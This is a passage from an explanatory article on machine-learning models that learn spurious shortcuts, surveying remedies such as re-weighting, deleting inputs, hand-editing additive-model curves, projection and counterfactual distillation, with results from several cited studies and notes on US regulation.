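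The main American guidance on bias in medical devices is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups. It was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen's *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (2026), and even a final version would contain recommendations, not binding rules. The FDA has finalized a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers changes to AI devices that a manufacturer plans in advance. If such a change involves retraining, someone has to inspect the model again.

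Colorado's 2021 insurance law addresses proxies more directly than most rules. It prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on such data, in ways that discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. Under the law as passed, using an input correlated with one of these characteristics is unfair only if a group suffers disproportionately and the harm exceeds what the input's relation to insurance losses can justify. An insurer that wants to defend a proxy therefore has to know both how strongly it predicts losses and how much it harms each group.

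## What should be done with a model that has learned one?

The right remedy depends on where the fault came from and what the model is for. Sometimes restricting the model's use is enough. The bank could keep its loan model for applicants who have a guarantor, because for them the low risk after three missed payments is real. For online loans without guarantors, the most direct repair is to add an input for whether the applicant has a guarantor, though the model would learn little from only 40 borrowers who had missed three payments and had no guarantor.

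| Remedy | When it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collect or re-weight cases | Someone knows how selection or recording distorted the data | A group with no cases has nothing to weight |
| Record the hidden variable | An input stands in for something the developer can measure | Telling combinations may be rare |
| Change the target | The model predicts a poor stand-in | Better labels may not exist |
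| Delete or redraw a term | The model is additive and experts know the curve is wrong for this use | Correlated inputs may carry the same effect |
| Constrain the model | Experts are sure which way an input should push | The constraint can hide a fault in the data |
| Retrain with a penalty | People can mark which parts of the input are irrelevant | The shortcut overlaps with the real signal |
| Do not deploy | Little is left without the shortcut, or nobody can check the repair | The old procedure continues, with its own errors |

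Re-weighting has a cost even when the weights are exact. In the two-hospital dataset, the 100 patients who broke the pattern counted five times each and the other 900 counted 0.56 times each. A common estimate of how many fairly sampled cases such data are worth is:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here that is 1,000² / 2,778, or 360. The developer's 1,000 X-rays provide about as much information as 360 fairly sampled ones would.

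If a model was trained to predict the wrong target, changing its inputs won't fix it. The health software would still have predicted cost instead of need, whatever its inputs. The researchers could train a better model only because they had medical records from which to get new labels.

### Deleting an input

Deleting a misleading input can fail to fix the model because other inputs take over its effect. Suppose that in a hospital's records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, those with asthma died half as often as the others because they got faster care. The records also list inhaler use, which is common among patients with asthma but has no effect of its own. If asthma is deleted and the model is retrained, it can predict a lower risk for inhaler users instead.

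| Patients | Number | Death rate in the records | Prediction from both inputs | Asthma deleted, model retrained | Asthma effect set to zero, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and inhaler | 900 | 5% | 5% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Asthma, no inhaler | 100 | 5% | 5% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Inhaler, no asthma | 100 | 10% | 10% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Neither | 8,900 | 10% | 10% | 9.9% | 10% |

Without the asthma column, the retrained model learns that 55 of the 1,000 inhaler users died. It still gives most asthmatic patients a misleadingly low risk, and now does the same for 100 people without asthma. Setting the asthma effect to zero in the finished model avoids this. That single edit is enough here only because the original model assigned the whole effect to asthma. If it had split the effect between asthma and inhalers, as the split model did with the hospital tag and site code, the developer would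 have to edit both terms.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows something similar in models with more weights than training cases. Such a model can fit its data in many ways, and training tends to settle on the smallest weights. In the paper's example, there is one training case with a target of 2, and its three inputs, one genuine and two spurious, each equal 1. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 for each input. If the developer removes one spurious input, the weight on the other rises from 2/3 to 1, so the model depends on it more.

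Removing a spurious input can also make predictions worse, even when it contains no information that the genuine inputs lack. Suppose the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, but z₂ is 0 in the only training case. A model trained without the spurious input s gives z₂ a weight of 0. If s = z₁ + 1.5z₂, a model that uses s gives z₂ an indirect weight of 1.5, which is closer to the true weight of 2. If s = z₁ − z₂, the indirect weight is −1, and removing s helps. The effect of removal therefore depends on which inputs vary among the people the model will be used on.

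Khani and Liang trained a network on celebrity portraits to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, using the photograph and a yes-or-no entry for earrings. They then removed the earrings entry and retrained the network.

| People in the photographs | Share | Accuracy with the earrings entry | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lipstick, no earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
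| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, which hid larger changes within groups. The group with both lost 11 points, and the group with only earrings gained 26. The researchers deliberately used just 1,000 labelled photographs. In another of their experiments, the gap between the two kinds of model shrank as the training set grew.

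In one experiment, removing terms such as "gay" and "Chinese" from a classifier of toxic comments raised accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" by 19 points, but lowered accuracy on toxic ones by 40. Part of that drop may not be a real loss, because the people who labelled the comments were biased. For example, they had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

To limit the loss of accuracy, Khani and Liang used the original model to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without the earrings entry on both those labels and the real ones. Overall accuracy rose to 83.2%, while accuracy for the group with only earrings stayed at 58.7%. The extra data helped little on the toxic comments.

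### Redrawing a curve by hand

In an additive model, a developer can change one curve without changing the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making these edits. It plots one curve at a time, and the user can select a section and flatten it, drag it, join its ends with a straight line, remove its effect, or make it only rise or only fall. For that last edit, the software finds the rising or falling curve that changes the scores least, giving more weight to values that many patients have.

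The team, which included physicians, edited the pneumonia model described earlier. They removed the asthma effect so the model assigns asthmatic patients an average risk, which they call conservative because the real risk may well be higher. They also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to that of slightly younger ones and smoothed the jump in the late eighties. Nobody knew what caused either pattern, but the physicians chose to edit them because they feared a wrongly low score would deprive an old person of care.

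A second model estimated which children needed treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the records of 26,564 young patients. Its risk curve dipped at temperatures of 103 to 104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down before they treat for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip. The team also made risk rise with faster breathing but rejected a straight line, which would have erased a plateau typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need sepsis treatment. They kept the risk high at very low blood pressures, even though many of those readings are probably errors, because they preferred false alarms to missed cases. In prostate screening, where false alarms do more harm, they would have put more weight on avoiding them.

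These edits do not change the model's target, which was whether doctors had treated the child for sepsis. The model still learned to predict doctors' decisions rather than the disease itself.

Seven data scientists also tried the tool on a model of loan repayment. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little. Five thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience of credit. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one because a model should not "punish people with no debt". Another wanted to ask finance experts first. A participant who liked the tool still worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

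GAM Changer saves every edit with a time and a written reason, and makes the user confirm each edit before saving the model. It also shows whom each edit affects. Raising the predicted risk for patients over 100 changed overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but the tool showed that the 28 patients affected in the sample were disproportionately women. Wang and colleagues concede that these features don't prevent careless or malicious edits.

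Edits made without such a record are even riskier. A later inspector sees a smooth, sensible curve and can't tell that someone edited it. When the developer next retrains the model, it will learn the old pattern from the data again, and nobody may remember to remove it.

### Repairing a neural network

A neural network has no curve to redraw, so a developer has to change what it has learned in less direct ways.

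In last-layer retraining, the developer assembles a small balanced dataset, with equal numbers of healthy and ill patients from each hospital, and retrains only the model's last layer on it. The method depends on the earlier layers already detecting the real signs of disease, and on the last layer merely giving the shortcut too much weight. Retraining is quick, but the size of the smallest group limits the size of the dataset.

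Projection uses a concept vector v, the direction in a layer's activations that represents the artefact. If v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the artefact, the projection replaces each image's activations a with:

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

If an image scores 3 along the direction v and clean images average 1, the correction changes the 3 to 1 and leaves everything at right angles to v the same. This works only if v does not also carry information about the disease.

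Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, report a case where projection badly damaged a network's accuracy. They trained the network on small photographs in ten classes, with a pattern pasted onto some of the pictures in one class. Projection cut accuracy on clean pictures of that class from 94.4% to 16.9%. Their own method, which they were comparing with projection, changes the weights of a layer so that a picture with the pattern produces the same activations as a cleaned copy. Before the change, accuracy was 5.6 points higher on pictures with the pattern than on clean ones. Using a single pair of pictures, the method reduced that gap to 1.9 points and kept clean accuracy at 94.3%.

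They also tried their method on skin images in which some of the harmless lesions, but none of the others, had a coloured patch beside them. The original network recognised 87.5% of harmless lesions with a patch and 61.5% of those without. After an edit based on ten cleaned images, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%. The network no longer depended on the patches, but it was no better at recognising harmless lesions without them.

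A penalty on explanations can influence what the network learns during training. People mark the irrelevant pixels of each image, and the developer adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, as Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, set out:

loss = error(f(x), y) + λ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x)‖² + β‖θ‖²

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, so the middle term is large when a small change to an irrelevant pixel would change the output. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, and λ and β set the strength of the two penalties.

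On skin images, this raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered the average across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues blame the gradient, which describes the network's response only at the exact training image. A network can be insensitive to the irrelevant pixels at that point and still react strongly when they change a little more. Keeping all the weights small reduces this problem but also makes real features harder to learn.

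Their version penalises the largest gradient they can find while varying the irrelevant pixels. When they searched by random sampling, worst-group accuracy on the skin images reached 78.2% and the average rose to 87.3%. On plant images, the same version lowered the average, and its worst-group accuracy varied by about 29 points between runs. A stricter version, which calculates an upper limit for the gradient, did much better on the plant images. They found that marking a fifth of the training examples can be enough, but the method still requires a shortcut that people can mark, and nobody can outline a scanner's effect on a whole X-ray.

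Counterfactual knowledge distillation creates the missing training cases. A generative network changes each image just enough to change the answer of the biased model, called the student. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then says whether the true class has changed. If the student switched from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark became bolder, the teacher says the person is still not smiling. The altered image is added to the training data with the label "not smiling", and the student trains again. The new data includes more unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, which were rare in the original data.

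### Comparing the repairs when data are scarce

Delzer and Bender tested these approaches under conditions meant to resemble medicine, with few images and an extreme imbalance. They used five image datasets:

- artificial squares, where the brightness of the square mattered and the brightness of the background was the shortcut
- smiling faces, with a watermark of varying boldness as the shortcut
- blond hair, with gender as the shortcut
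- breast-cancer metastases in tissue images, with the colour cast of two hospitals as the shortcut
- the maturity of ovarian follicles, with follicle size as the shortcut

The first four datasets each had two versions. In the symmetric version, both classes had a rare group that made up 1% of the images, and in the asymmetric version only one class did. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so a rare group had eight images for training and two for validation. The follicle dataset was too small to resample, so it had only one version, bringing the total to nine settings. Its smallest group was about 8%.

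A validation score can be very misleading. In the symmetric version, the uncorrected tissue model was right on 99.0% of validation images but only 55.3% of images in a balanced test set, and 9.2% of images in its worst group.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups in each test set, with correct group labels supplied by the researchers. "Group weighting" is Group DRO, which gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors. The "concept penalty" penalizes sensitivity, measured as (∇f · v)², to the artefact's concept vector v, so it does not need marked pixels.

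| Setting | Uncorrected | Distillation | Concept penalty | Projection | Group weighting | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
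| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

Distillation was best in six of the nine settings. On asymmetric tissue images, it did not improve average accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging whether an altered tissue image still shows cancer requires a pathologist.

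Two features of the design favoured distillation. Its teacher was a network trained on unbiased data rather than a person, and a developer with this problem would not have such a network. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training images that the models had mostly memorised, which left few errors to correct, although its inventors recommend using images held back from training. Bender is the first author of the paper that introduced distillation, so a comparison by another team would be useful.

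Projection improved the average in all nine of Delzer and Bender's settings, whereas Yang and colleagues report a collapse. The results may differ because Delzer and Bender retrained the later layers after projecting and tried every layer to find the best place to project.

All the methods in the table except distillation need to know which training images contain the shortcut. Developers rarely have such labels, so Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. In four of the nine settings they got no usable labels. These were both versions of the blond-hair data, the asymmetric smiling faces and the symmetric tissue images. (Their text lists the symmetric smiling faces instead, but their tables include results for those and none for the asymmetric ones.)

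Even some of the usable labels were poor. Of 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy put in the bold-watermark group, only 20% belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, the concept penalty left the follicle model at 68.8%, worse than with no repair.

In some failures, SpRAy had found a different pattern, grouping tissue images by a black bar that appeared on a few of them and portraits by background colour. Either finding might have been useful to an inspector who wasn't looking for a particular shortcut. But the successes required long searches through settings, and the researchers usually had to outline the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have repeated the successes.

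### Checking a repair on biased data

A successful repair often lowers the ordinary validation score, because the shortcut also works on the validation data. In the two-hospital example, replacing the tag model with the lung model lowers the score by five points. A failed repair can lower the score too, so a drop doesn't show whether the repair worked.

Accuracy by group is more informative, but only with enough cases that break the pattern. If a model is right for a share p of a group and the developer tests it on n members, the standard error is:

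√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 28 percentage points with two cases and 4 points with 100. Collecting 100 healthy patients from hospital A would therefore be a better test of a repair than collecting thousands more typical patients. If such cases are scarce, trying fewer settings also helps. Delzer and Bender think group weighting gave steadier results partly because it had few settings to tune. When they applied projection to the asymmetric blond-hair data, they chose an early layer because of the two validation images in the rare group, but a middle layer did best on the test set.

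A developer who can edit the artefact does not need unbiased data to test whether the model relies on it. Khani and Liang tested each portrait with both values of the earrings entry and counted the network as right only if it was right both times. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7%. A model without the entry passes this test automatically, but it could still rely on the earrings visible in the photograph, so the developer has to edit the photograph as well.

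If group labels are not available, the generative network can alter images to change the repaired model's answer, and an expert can judge whether the true class has changed too. The share of images where the expert says it has should approach 100% as the model stops relying on shortcuts. Delzer and Bender used this share to decide how long to train the distilled models. They needed an expert who could recognise the class and a generative network that made realistic changes, but they could not be sure that its changes to tissue images were realistic.

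The developer should then reinspect the repaired model from the beginning, because it may now rely more on another feature. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a lipstick model that also used earrings, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

Sometimes the checks show that a model isn't worth repairing. Removing the shortcuts from the New York hip-fracture network would have left almost nothing, so its developers would have needed new images or a network that could detect fine cracks. A model also shouldn't be deployed if a mistake could be fatal and nobody can gather enough of the rare cases to test a repair. The pneumonia team of the 1990s was in roughly that position when it set its neural networks aside.
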